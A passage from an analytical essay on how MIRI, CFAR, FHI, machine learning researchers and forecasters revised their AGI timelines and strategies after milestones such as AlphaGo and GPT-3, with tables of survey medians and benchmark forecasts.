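The first three are reasons to think the field will move faster, and the fourth is a reason to think it has less far to go. To use invented numbers, if AGI needed ten more breakthroughs and researchers made one every three years, it would be 30 years away. If AlphaGo lowered the number needed to eight, the wait would fall to 24 years. If money and talent instead shortened the gap between breakthroughs to two and a half years, the wait would fall to 25 years. Both changes together would bring it to 20. MIRI didn't say how much weight it gave each reason, so AlphaGo might have accounted for most of its revision or very little. The reasons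 also overlap, since results like AlphaGo's probably helped attract the money and the people.

In a footnote, MIRI wrote that AlphaGo had led it to lower its estimate of how many major conceptual breakthroughs AI would need to rival people in other domains. It did not think the program was a large conceptual advance, but it was struck that "contemporary techniques run into surprisingly few obstacles when scaled" to a task as hard for people, and as dependent on pattern recognition, as professional Go. Within a few months, fairly general algorithms with a great deal of computing power had gone from losing to the weakest professionals to dominating the best.

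Brundage's point that much of AlphaGo's lead came from hardware does little to weaken this argument. If a known method needed only more hardware to beat the best players, that supports MIRI's claim that few new ideas were necessary. The argument is weaker when extended from Go to other domains, because DeepMind could not simulate and score most other tasks as it could Go, and the AlphaGo of that time still learned partly from human games.

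### How large the revision was

MIRI's researchers did not agree on a timeline. Their combined estimate was a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have developed AGI by 2035. But on average, research staff assigned "moderately higher" probability to AGI before 2035 than they had "a year or two ago".

Because 2035 is a fixed date, a moving forecast window cannot fully explain the revision. But "moderately higher" is imprecise. If the average probability rose from 20% to 30%, for example, the odds grew by a factor of about 1.7. That increase would reflect all four reasons combined, so AlphaGo's own likelihood ratio would have been quite small.

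The comparison date is also vague, since "a year or two ago" could mean anything from spring 2015 to spring 2016. In spring 2015 nobody outside DeepMind knew about AlphaGo, but by spring 2016 MIRI's staff had seen it beat Lee, and Yudkowsky had already written on Facebook that it was a sign of short timelines. If staff were comparing their views with those they held in spring 2016, some may have already taken AlphaGo into account in the earlier figure.

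### What MIRI said it would change

MIRI said the prospect of earlier AGI would change its strategy in two ways. First, it would focus more on its relationships with the organisations already building AGI or working on its safety, because fewer important newcomers would have time to appear if AGI came soon. It said it most wanted to exchange ideas with OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI and Open Philanthropy. Second, it would change its research priorities, because some lines of research would take too long to produce useful results and an early AGI was more likely to resemble the machine learning of the time.

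MIRI planned to explore some new research directions and to keep that work unpublished at least through late 2017. It did this partly to avoid publishing anything that might help others build AGI sooner, and partly to spare researchers from weighing that danger for every new result. It was also hiring software engineers to test safety ideas related to machine learning. Nate Soares, its executive director, handed over some of his management and communications work to spend more time on research.

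MIRI added that it had "already been trending" in both directions for various reasons, and was now moving "more quickly and confidently" because of the shorter timeline. One earlier reason it gave, unrelated to AlphaGo, was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of practical safety problems that researchers at Google and OpenAI published in 2016. MIRI had responded by spending less time on outreach to AI researchers in general and more on working with people it knew at the leading laboratories.

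### The machine learning agenda of 2016

MIRI's earlier announcements support this. Since 2014 it had worked mainly on mathematical questions about reasoning and decision-making, such as how a system should reason about itself or assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't proved. On 4 May 2016, less than two months after the Lee Sedol match, MIRI (2016) announced that half its research team, three people led by Jessica Taylor, would instead spend most of their time for at least a year studying what to do if methods like the machine learning of the time created AGI.

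Taylor's group listed eight problems. One was how a program could recognise cases that its training data did not settle. For example, if every training picture of a tank was taken on a cloudy day and every picture without a tank on a sunny one, the program should ask for help when it sees a tank in sunshine. Others included overseeing a system whose work is hard to check and limiting a system's side effects.

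The main reason Taylor gave for the new agenda was that "impressive progress in deep learning" in recent years suggested that fairly simple methods could be powerful and general. She named no particular result. She very likely had AlphaGo in mind, as the most famous recent example, but she was referring to several years of progress. She also expected the work to be easier to share with machine learning researchers than MIRI's more mathematical projects. In a strategy update that August, MIRI (2016) again said that one of several reasons for the agenda was the chance to draw such researchers into alignment work.

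None of this required a forecast that AGI was close. In May, Taylor described MIRI's general research as agnostic about when AI would match people. In slides for an August workshop, her group and Yudkowsky listed among the agenda's assumptions that AGI "might be developed soon (in the next 20 years)" and that it was useful to focus on that possibility. A group can plan for an early date without thinking it likely, as Open Philanthropy did with its 10% estimate.

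MIRI and Open Philanthropy also consulted some of the same people. Taylor thanked Chris Olah, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt for discussions, and Karnofsky relied most on the same three advisers for the estimate he published that month. The two organisations' growing interest in deep learning is therefore weaker evidence than two independent judgements would have been.

Disappointing progress on its newest agenda, Taylor's, might also have made MIRI more willing to try new directions by 2017, whatever it thought about timelines. Soares scored each year's progress from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable) and compared it with his predictions. For 2016, he had predicted a 3 in both error tolerance and value specification, the areas that covered most of Taylor's agenda, but error tolerance scored 1 and value specification 2. He predicted only a 1 in each for 2017, partly because fewer hours were assigned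 to published research. MIRI didn't present these scores as a reason for its change of strategy.

### The new directions

MIRI had wanted to run several research programmes at once since at least 2015 but lacked the staff. In a December 2017 fundraising post on the EA Forum, MIRI (2017) said it was now going ahead, "following recent changes to our overall picture of the strategic landscape". It also had far more money, having raised about $3.16 million that year, including a single donation of $1.01 million and the first $1.25 million of a three-year grant from Open Philanthropy. It planned to hire about ten more researchers and engineers over two years.

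Soares described the new work in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), though he gave few technical details. The work's most ambitious aim was to find new foundations for optimisation, a program's search for good solutions. Neural networks rely on gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to their weights to reduce error. MIRI wanted something as widely applicable that people could understand from the start. Its programmers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a language closely tied to mathematical logic.

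Soares wrote that "we are not particularly focused on deep neural networks ourselves". He thought that an AGI built on principles like those of current systems would be too opaque to align, even if researchers made such systems much more robust. MIRI therefore treated progress in deep learning, such as AlphaGo, as a reason to hurry towards an alternative. This differs from what might have been expected if AGI was likely to come soon and to resemble current machine learning, which was that MIRI would study neural networks more closely.

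But the plan needed enough time for researchers to find the new foundations and for the people building AGI to use them. Soares acknowledged that if deep learning was already very close to AGI, most of the value of MIRI's work would have to come from applying it directly to deep learning systems. Someone who took the short timelines more seriously than he did could reasonably have chosen Taylor's agenda over his.

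He wrote that haste was essential and that many at MIRI were "somewhat alarmed by the speed of recent machine learning progress". He mentioned AlphaGo separately, as an example of a program that reasons only about a simple artificial world and so doesn't raise some of the harder safety problems. He also wrote that a colleague, Benya Fallenstein, had begun the predecessor of the new work about three years earlier. That puts its origin in late 2015, around the time AlphaGo played Fan Hui in private, so the public result can't have inspired the work, though AlphaGo could have led MIRI to put more people on it.

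### The decision to stop publishing

In the same post, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its research private unless it had a specific reason to release it. One reason was that MIRI was in a hurry, and he thought researchers would work faster if they didn't have to explain half-formed ideas to outsiders. He also thought they would think more freely if they could decide later whether an idea was safe to share.

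But short timelines also weakened the case for secrecy. Soares feared that a good theory of how to align AI might help other researchers build more capable systems, much as probability theory had contributed to machine learning. This would take years, so if AGI was almost here, MIRI's ideas wouldn't have time to make much difference to anyone's progress towards it. Soares acknowledged this, but he noted that MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines and said he didn't want a policy that was safe only if timelines were short.

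He also explained that MIRI hadn't adopted the policy earlier because secrecy makes it harder to recruit researchers, get feedback and persuade donors. By 2018 MIRI had more money, and other groups had taken over much of the work of explaining AI risk to the public. These changes made the drawbacks of secrecy easier to bear, and neither depended on how soon AGI would come.

### The verdict of December 2020

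In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue parts of the work and others turned to new experiments. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year, almost four times its 2017 budget, partly because of the pandemic.

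MIRI published the verdict nearly seven months after OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, but did not mention GPT-3 in it. The main reason MIRI gave was slow progress, which its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) summed up as "less concrete progress than we expected". MIRI had already reported steady progress but poor concrete results a year earlier, before GPT-3.

Timelines played a part. Soares said he and his colleagues lost hope partly because they were moving too slowly "given our sense of how far off AGI may be" and how difficult they thought alignment was. That could happen without their timelines shortening again. Suppose a team expects AGI in 20 years and thinks its project will take 15. If it learns after three years that the project will take another 25, it should probably stop, even if its AGI forecast hasn't changed. GPT-3 could have made Soares expect AGI sooner without his saying so, but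 slow research was enough to justify the decision.

MIRI also did not turn to the methods behind GPT-3. Its leaders remained pessimistic about most alignment proposals from other groups and expected their own next directions to differ from those popular elsewhere. However, MIRI researcher Evan Hubinger published a comparison of eleven proposals for making advanced AI safe, which covered the leading approaches based on the assumption that current methods would lead to such AI. MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

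### The Center for Applied Rationality

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on how to think more clearly, announced a new focus on AI safety on 3 December 2016. Until then it had presented itself as "cause-neutral", meaning it did not favour one way of improving the world over others. In *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* (2016), Anna Salamon compared the change to MIRI's earlier reorganisation under Muehlhauser, which had given a confused institution a clear structure.

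CFAR wrote that it cared "a lot" about AI safety. It believed the work was limited more by how well people thought together than by how many people supported it, so it planned to train AI researchers, members of the effective altruism movement and others who might work on the problem. These reasons don't explain why CFAR changed its mission in 2016. Salamon left "the causes of this mission-change" for a later post, along with the question of how far it was a change at all.

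CFAR's announcement may have made an old priority official more than it changed the organisation's focus. In a footnote to a follow-up nine days later, Salamon regretted how she had handled the mission with two colleagues who joined in 2012 intending to build a cause-neutral organisation. One donor replied that he had long suspected CFAR of favouring certain causes. CFAR also had close ties to MIRI, and by 2018 Salamon was both CFAR's president and a member of MIRI's board. *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* (Zolayvar, 2016) put the change into a single sentence for discussion, and Salamon replied that she hadn't yet worked out how to state CFAR's purpose clearly.

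Another donor worried that if CFAR officially held that AI risk was the most important cause, its staff would be tempted to develop and teach habits of thought that led people to agree. Salamon promised to give students the information they would want, even if it might lead them to what CFAR considered the wrong conclusion. The donor's worry matters for anyone counting how many people in this community came to think AI was urgent, because some of them had learned how to weigh evidence at an organisation that had already taken a position.

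### The Future of Humanity Institute

FHI expanded its work on AI policy in 2016, the year of AlphaGo's victories. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* (2016), Bostrom finished a paper on openness in AI development in April, and in December he and two colleagues released another on policy for machine superintelligence. FHI also hired Miles Brundage, who had published an analysis of AlphaGo in March. The review describes this work by listing papers, appointments and collaborations, so it is poor evidence of FHI's motives, including whether AlphaGo pushed the institute further towards AI.

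FHI first began to focus on AI before AlexNet won its contest, so none of the milestones could have caused that shift. In his 2024 history of the institute, Anders Sandberg traces it to Bostrom's work on the book that became *Superintelligence*.

### The reasons classified

The table sorts these statements by their strongest link to AI results. "General AI progress" means that the organisation cited advances in AI but didn't name any of the milestones as a reason. "No reason found" means that the statement describes a change without explaining it, though the organisation may have explained it elsewhere.

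| Statement | Date | Class | Wording | When written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, open letter calling for safety research | January 2015 | General AI progress | "remarkable successes in various component tasks" | At the time |
| MIRI, machine learning agenda | May 2016 | General AI progress | "impressive progress in deep learning" | At the time |
| CFAR, new focus on AI safety | December 2016 | No reason found | "the causes of this mission-change" left for a later post | At the time |
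| Future of Humanity Institute, work on AI strategy | 2016 | No reason found | "laid the groundwork for several important collaborations" | At the time |
| MIRI, revised timeline and strategy | April 2017 | Named milestone | "AI successes like AlphaGo" | At the time, about a change over the previous year or two |
| MIRI, new directions and secrecy | November 2018 | General AI progress | "the speed of recent machine learning progress" | At the time for secrecy, over a year later for the research |
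| MIRI, end of main effort on those directions | December 2020 | Other reasons only | "we were moving too slowly" | At the time |
| Sandberg, FHI's first turn to AI | 2024 | Other reasons only | Bostrom's chapter on AI outgrew his book | More than ten years later |

Among the statements in the table, only MIRI's 2017 post gives a milestone as a reason, and it is one of four reasons in that post. None of the statements gives AlexNet, GPT-2 or GPT-3 as a reason. The statements are not independent, since four of them come from MIRI and the organisations were closely connected.

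The first two classes are also less distinct than they look. Taylor may have been thinking mainly of AlphaGo when she wrote about deep learning in general. An organisation might also name AlphaGo because readers will have heard of it, even though a long run of less famous results persuaded its staff. This is less likely in MIRI's case, because its footnote explains what MIRI learned from AlphaGo in particular about the number of breakthroughs needed.

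Statements from the time are stronger evidence than later ones because the writers didn't yet know which results would come to seem important. Someone explaining a 2016 decision today knows about ChatGPT and may remember the early milestones as more decisive than they were. Memory can also be wrong in other ways, as Yudkowsky's later recollection of the forecasts for the Lee Sedol match suggests. Sandberg's dates are more reliable than his explanations because conferences and appointments leave records, and people often don't write down their reasons.

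Even statements made at the time may not be candid, though. MIRI published its December 2017 plans in an appeal for donations, which gave it an incentive to make its work sound urgent. Its April 2017 strategy post was partly a recollection, because MIRI was describing how its staff's views had changed over the previous year or two, more than a year after DeepMind announced AlphaGo's first win.

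## Whether the revisions came when the evidence did

For each milestone, the table lists the first known change in someone's expectations about AGI and the first agenda shift whose published reasons included the result.

| Milestone | Result public | First recorded revision | First agenda shift citing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet results | From autumn 2012 | During 2015 (Karnofsky) | May 2016 (Open Philanthropy) |
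| AlphaGo | 27 January 2016 | 27 January 2016 (Yudkowsky) | May 2016 (Open Philanthropy) |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | None known | None known |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | None known | None known |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | August 2020 (Irpan) | None known |

People may have changed their minds long before they said so, as Irpan could have done at any time after 2015. People who changed their minds are also overrepresented in the records, since hardly anyone publishes a post to say that AlphaGo didn't change their timeline.

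Evidence for a result can also come before the result, as the scaling paper came before GPT-3. There is no record of anyone changing their predicted date for AGI when AlphaGo Zero passed Brundage's test of learning from self-play alone.

### The argument that people reacted too late

In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that people were waiting for a fire alarm that would never ring. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody responded.

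Yudkowsky thought the students failed to act more from embarrassment than from doubt. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, but when an alarm sounds, everyone knows that everyone else has been warned, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected every sign of AGI, short of AGI itself, to remain open to dispute. AlphaGo had impressed him, but he thought it would take statistics from a thousand Earths to establish that a Go victory reliably comes ten years before AGI.

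Yudkowsky also argued that experts are poor judges of how far off an advance is. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. At an AI conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel that had agreed AGI was far off to name the least impressive thing they were certain AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two panellists answered, and one named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best programs then scored 50% to 60%, and within a few months one reached about 70%.

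The Wright example is selective because it leaves out inventors who correctly said flight was decades away, and Yudkowsky conceded that people had made such predictions. His examples weaken forecasts of a distant AGI without showing that AGI is near. His main complaint was about inaction, and he borrowed Stuart Russell's comparison with aliens due to land in thirty years, for whom people should start preparing immediately. Accepting these arguments does not require changing a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

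Carlsmith made a more exact complaint in a 2023 essay, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made many people more worried about AI. He was writing about the probability of an AI catastrophe, not the date of AGI. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be frighteningly capable. They would put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their probability today should then be:

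0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%

Carlsmith worried that people put the risk of catastrophe at something like 10% today, because a future system feels abstract, then jump to 50% once they can use it. He thought he had made this mistake himself. In his earlier report he had put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these implied a risk of only about 8% if such AI arrived, and he realised he would be far more frightened than that when it did.

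By conservation of expected evidence, people should give at most a 1/x chance to their credence in a claim ever rising x-fold. Someone at 1% should be at least 90% sure of never reaching 10%. Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, so in 2020 she could consistently have given up to a 43% chance (15/35) of ever reaching 35%. One revision of this size is therefore only weak evidence that she had been slow to update.

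Carlsmith also described a case in which someone should expect to become more worried. A traveller on a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill her, so she puts her risk of death at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. She will probably see no sign, and her estimate should then rise to 10%, even though she still expects to survive. If it rises to 50% instead, the missing sign doesn't fully explain the change.

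Carlsmith dated scaling laws for deep learning to 2017, or at the latest 2020. He had expected language models to improve quickly, yet part of him was still surprised when he tried the new ones. If many others reacted this way, the alarm of 2023 came about three years after much of the evidence for it. Carlsmith allowed that being close to something can also distort judgement. For example, a person with a fear of flying knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will go up once they board, but they shouldn't raise it in advance.

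The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in November 2026. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as before, and many people shortened their timelines. Mowshowitz thought that anyone who made a major revision "had previously made a mistake". This is too strong as a general rule, since a large revision is right when the evidence was unlikely beforehand. His better argument was that people inside the companies had already been saying much the same thing.

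### The arguments that they were right, or overreacted

The revisions look better timed if AlexNet alone justified only a small change in forecasts. The later results in vision, speech and Atari games were much better evidence that the method was general, and Karnofsky revised his view in 2015, while those results were still coming in. A careful forecaster can also revise several times in the same direction, according to Lewis's defence of predictable revisions.

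Others think people revised their views too much, because the results were narrow or close to the existing trend. Hanson's and Brundage's doubts about AlphaGo support this view, at least for the reactions of January 2016. Such doubts apply less to GPT-3, which was less narrow and, by staying close to the trend, gave evidence that scaling still worked.

A critic of Yudkowsky's forecasting record pointed out that people can be early because they need less evidence than others, rather than because they interpret it better. He thought Yudkowsky's older predictions, including some about nanotechnology, suggested a bias towards dramatic claims, though he admitted cherry-picking them. Another reader replied that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record. Either way, Yudkowsky's quick response to AlphaGo doesn't by itself show that he judged it well.

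### What machine learning researchers expected

AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading machine learning venues four times, which allows a comparison with researchers outside the existential-risk organisations. Its definition of HLMI is more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

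| Answers collected | Authors invited | Respondents | Median date for a 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | Equivalent chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two conferences | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 1.5% |
| 2022 | Two conferences | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 1.9% |
| October 2023 | Six venues | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2.8% |
| December 2024 | Six venues | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 3.8% |

The dates come from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, whose article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the latest survey. AI Impacts published that survey in September 2026, more than 18 months after collecting the answers. Some later accounts give 2060 for the 2022 survey. The last column gives the constant yearly chance of HLMI that would produce each median.

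The median forecast moved only two years between 2016 and 2022, although AlphaGo Zero, GPT-2, the scaling paper and GPT-3 all came out in that period. It then moved twelve years in the "eventful fourteen months" before the 2023 survey, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and five more by the end of 2024. So 17 of the 19 years of movement came more than two years after GPT-3's release.

People in existential-risk organisations revised their forecasts earlier than these researchers did. In 2017, Ord's eight colleagues at FHI had a median forecast of 2034, while the broader field's most recent figure was 2061. But this difference can't show that FHI was right. Most machine learning researchers may have ignored good evidence until they could talk to a chatbot, which would fit Carlsmith's account, or ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have given them much better evidence than GPT-3 had.

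How forecasts moved before 2022 also depends on the question. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 the median answer was 121 years away, or about 2137. It was 2164 in the 2022 survey, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. The median therefore moved about 27 years later between 2016 and 2022, a period that included GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2023 the forecasts moved sharply earlier on both questions, so that shift doesn't depend on the wording, but the earlier surveys show no clear shift in either direction.

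These answers are also hard to reconcile. Machines that could do every task could do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In 2024 the date for occupations was 56 years later, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Yudkowsky took the similar gap in 2016 as a sign that people were giving estimates they had no way of making. The surveys are probably better evidence of changes in opinion than of when HLMI will arrive.

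Even the changes need some caution, because different people answered each time and the pool grew from two venues to six. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey as the largest of its kind. Most groups responded to it at similar rates, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may still attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. In the 2024 survey, 10% of those invited replied. Employees of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, since these companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used. If people who work on the newest systems expect faster progress, the median could be too late.

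The surveys also have some ties to the existential-risk community. Katja Grace, who led all four, gave Carlsmith the waterfall example. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object to the effective altruism movement's focus on speculative dangers. However, the thousands of researchers who answered the questions AI Impacts chose had no such ties.

The surveys partly support Yudkowsky's fire alarm argument. He had expected people to remain roughly as uncertain as they were in 2017 until very near the end. Views shifted faster and more broadly in 2023 than that prediction implied, but people still didn't agree. When asked in 2024 what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% of respondents chose faster than the current pace and 34% chose slower.

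### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked within a few years, unlike survey answers about AGI. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who had advised Karnofsky in 2015 and was by then a professor at Berkeley, organised a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Forecasters competed for prizes by predicting the best scores on four AI benchmarks as of June each year from 2022 to 2025.

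| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, problems from school mathematics competitions | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | 57% | 68% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73% | 75% |
| Classifying small pictures that someone has altered to fool the program | 70% | 67% |

The MATH forecast was much too low. The forecasters had not expected a score of around 50% until 2025, but Google reached it three years earlier with Minerva, a language model it had trained further on scientific and mathematical text. Minerva wrote many solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer. Steinhardt had thought the forecasters' predictions surprisingly fast, and believed that most machine learning researchers expected slower progress.

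The forecasters' two large errors were both on tests for language models. They were close on video, and progress on altered pictures was slower than they expected. The errors are therefore better evidence that people underestimated language models than that they underestimated AI in general.

A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk. Between June and October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade each other. The tournament ended just before ChatGPT came out. In 2025 the institute compared some of the forecasts with what had happened.

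| What had happened by mid-2025 | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, superforecasters gave these outcomes a probability of about 10% and experts about 25%. Superforecasters' median date for AI reaching the gold-medal standard was 2035 and experts' was 2030, but AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups had known about GPT-3 for two years and still underestimated progress, which counts against the view that people had overreacted to it, at least on language and mathematics.

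Four related questions support only limited conclusions. In a LessWrong discussion in 2022, one reader argued that if forecasts kept underestimating progress, human-level AI would probably also come sooner than expected. Another commenter replied that there were few data points, and that an analysis of Metaculus's AI questions had found weak evidence that forecasters expected more progress than occurred. That commenter had recently moved their median for human-level AI earlier, to about 2050, partly because of MATH.

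### Why missed benchmarks don't settle AGI dates

When a program does well on a task surprisingly early, either AI has improved more than people thought or the task was easier than they thought. In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that the first impressive tasks AI manages will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. For example, researchers learned more about chess from Deep Blue's victory than they did about how close AGI was.

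Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is progressing fast overall and, independently, a 20% chance that a certain benchmark is easier than it looks. For simplicity, assume that an early high score will come only if at least one of these is true, and that either is enough to produce it. The probability of the score is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. If it comes, her estimate of the chance of fast progress rises to 0.30/0.44, or 68%. If she had instead given a 60% chance to the benchmark being easy, the same score would raise that estimate only to 42%.

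AGI also can't arrive before the last of the abilities it requires. If someone expects AI to master mathematics by 2035 and to manage long, messy projects by 2050, their AGI date is 2050. An Olympiad gold in 2025 would be ten years early, but it wouldn't change that date unless it also made them expect the second ability sooner. It often should, since the two abilities may depend on the same methods, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much sooner.

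Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark automatically. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that this makes AI look closer to doing people's jobs than it is. METR measures AI systems by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks they can complete. Naam compared forecasts based on those measurements with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and found that AI managed much shorter tasks in real work and that the gap was widening. So a forecaster could predict benchmark scores that were far too low and still be about right, or even too early, on when AGI would arrive.

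The tournament's participants disagreed about more than the speed of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between how accurate they were on the questions with known answers and how much long-term existential risk they saw. Still, the wrong forecasts are a reason to reconsider any AGI date that relied on the same beliefs about how quickly AI would improve. For example, someone who expected AGI in 2060 partly because they thought mathematics would take AI until 2035 now has one less reason for that date.

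### Revisions in both directions

Recent forecasts have moved both earlier and later. If people had revised only towards earlier dates, that would be some reason to suspect they were always behind the evidence. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that while they were writing it, Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, moved from 2027 to 2028.

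That December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, partly because the group now expected less help from AI with AI research before that point. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said many people had also moved their dates later over the past year as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were, according to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa*, a Croatian summary of a Guardian article.

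The group then began moving its forecasts earlier instead. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group shortened its timelines slightly again. In the title of its November update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the group said that the intelligence explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All".

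These reversals make it risky to judge the forecasts of 2012–2022 by what people currently expect. Early dates would have looked worse in an assessment written in January 2026 than in one written that November, although AGI's arrival was still in dispute at both times. Kokotajlo moved his dates both earlier and later, as one would expect under Carlsmith's standard from someone following the evidence closely, but this doesn't show that his dates are right.

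Other current forecasts are much later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. AGI was defined as AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The survey also asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Superforecasters had expected slower AI progress than experts did in 2022, but on this software question they now expected faster progress.

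Researchers also disagree about whether AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers in October 2026. About 22% said that it did, another 44% expected it within five years, and 4% thought it impossible. The poll was small and the definition loose, so these shares are a poor guide to the whole field. But 52% of respondents said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 19 of the 103 must have believed this while also believing that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Their short timelines didn't depend on few breakthroughs remaining, the connection Yudkowsky had drawn from AlphaGo.
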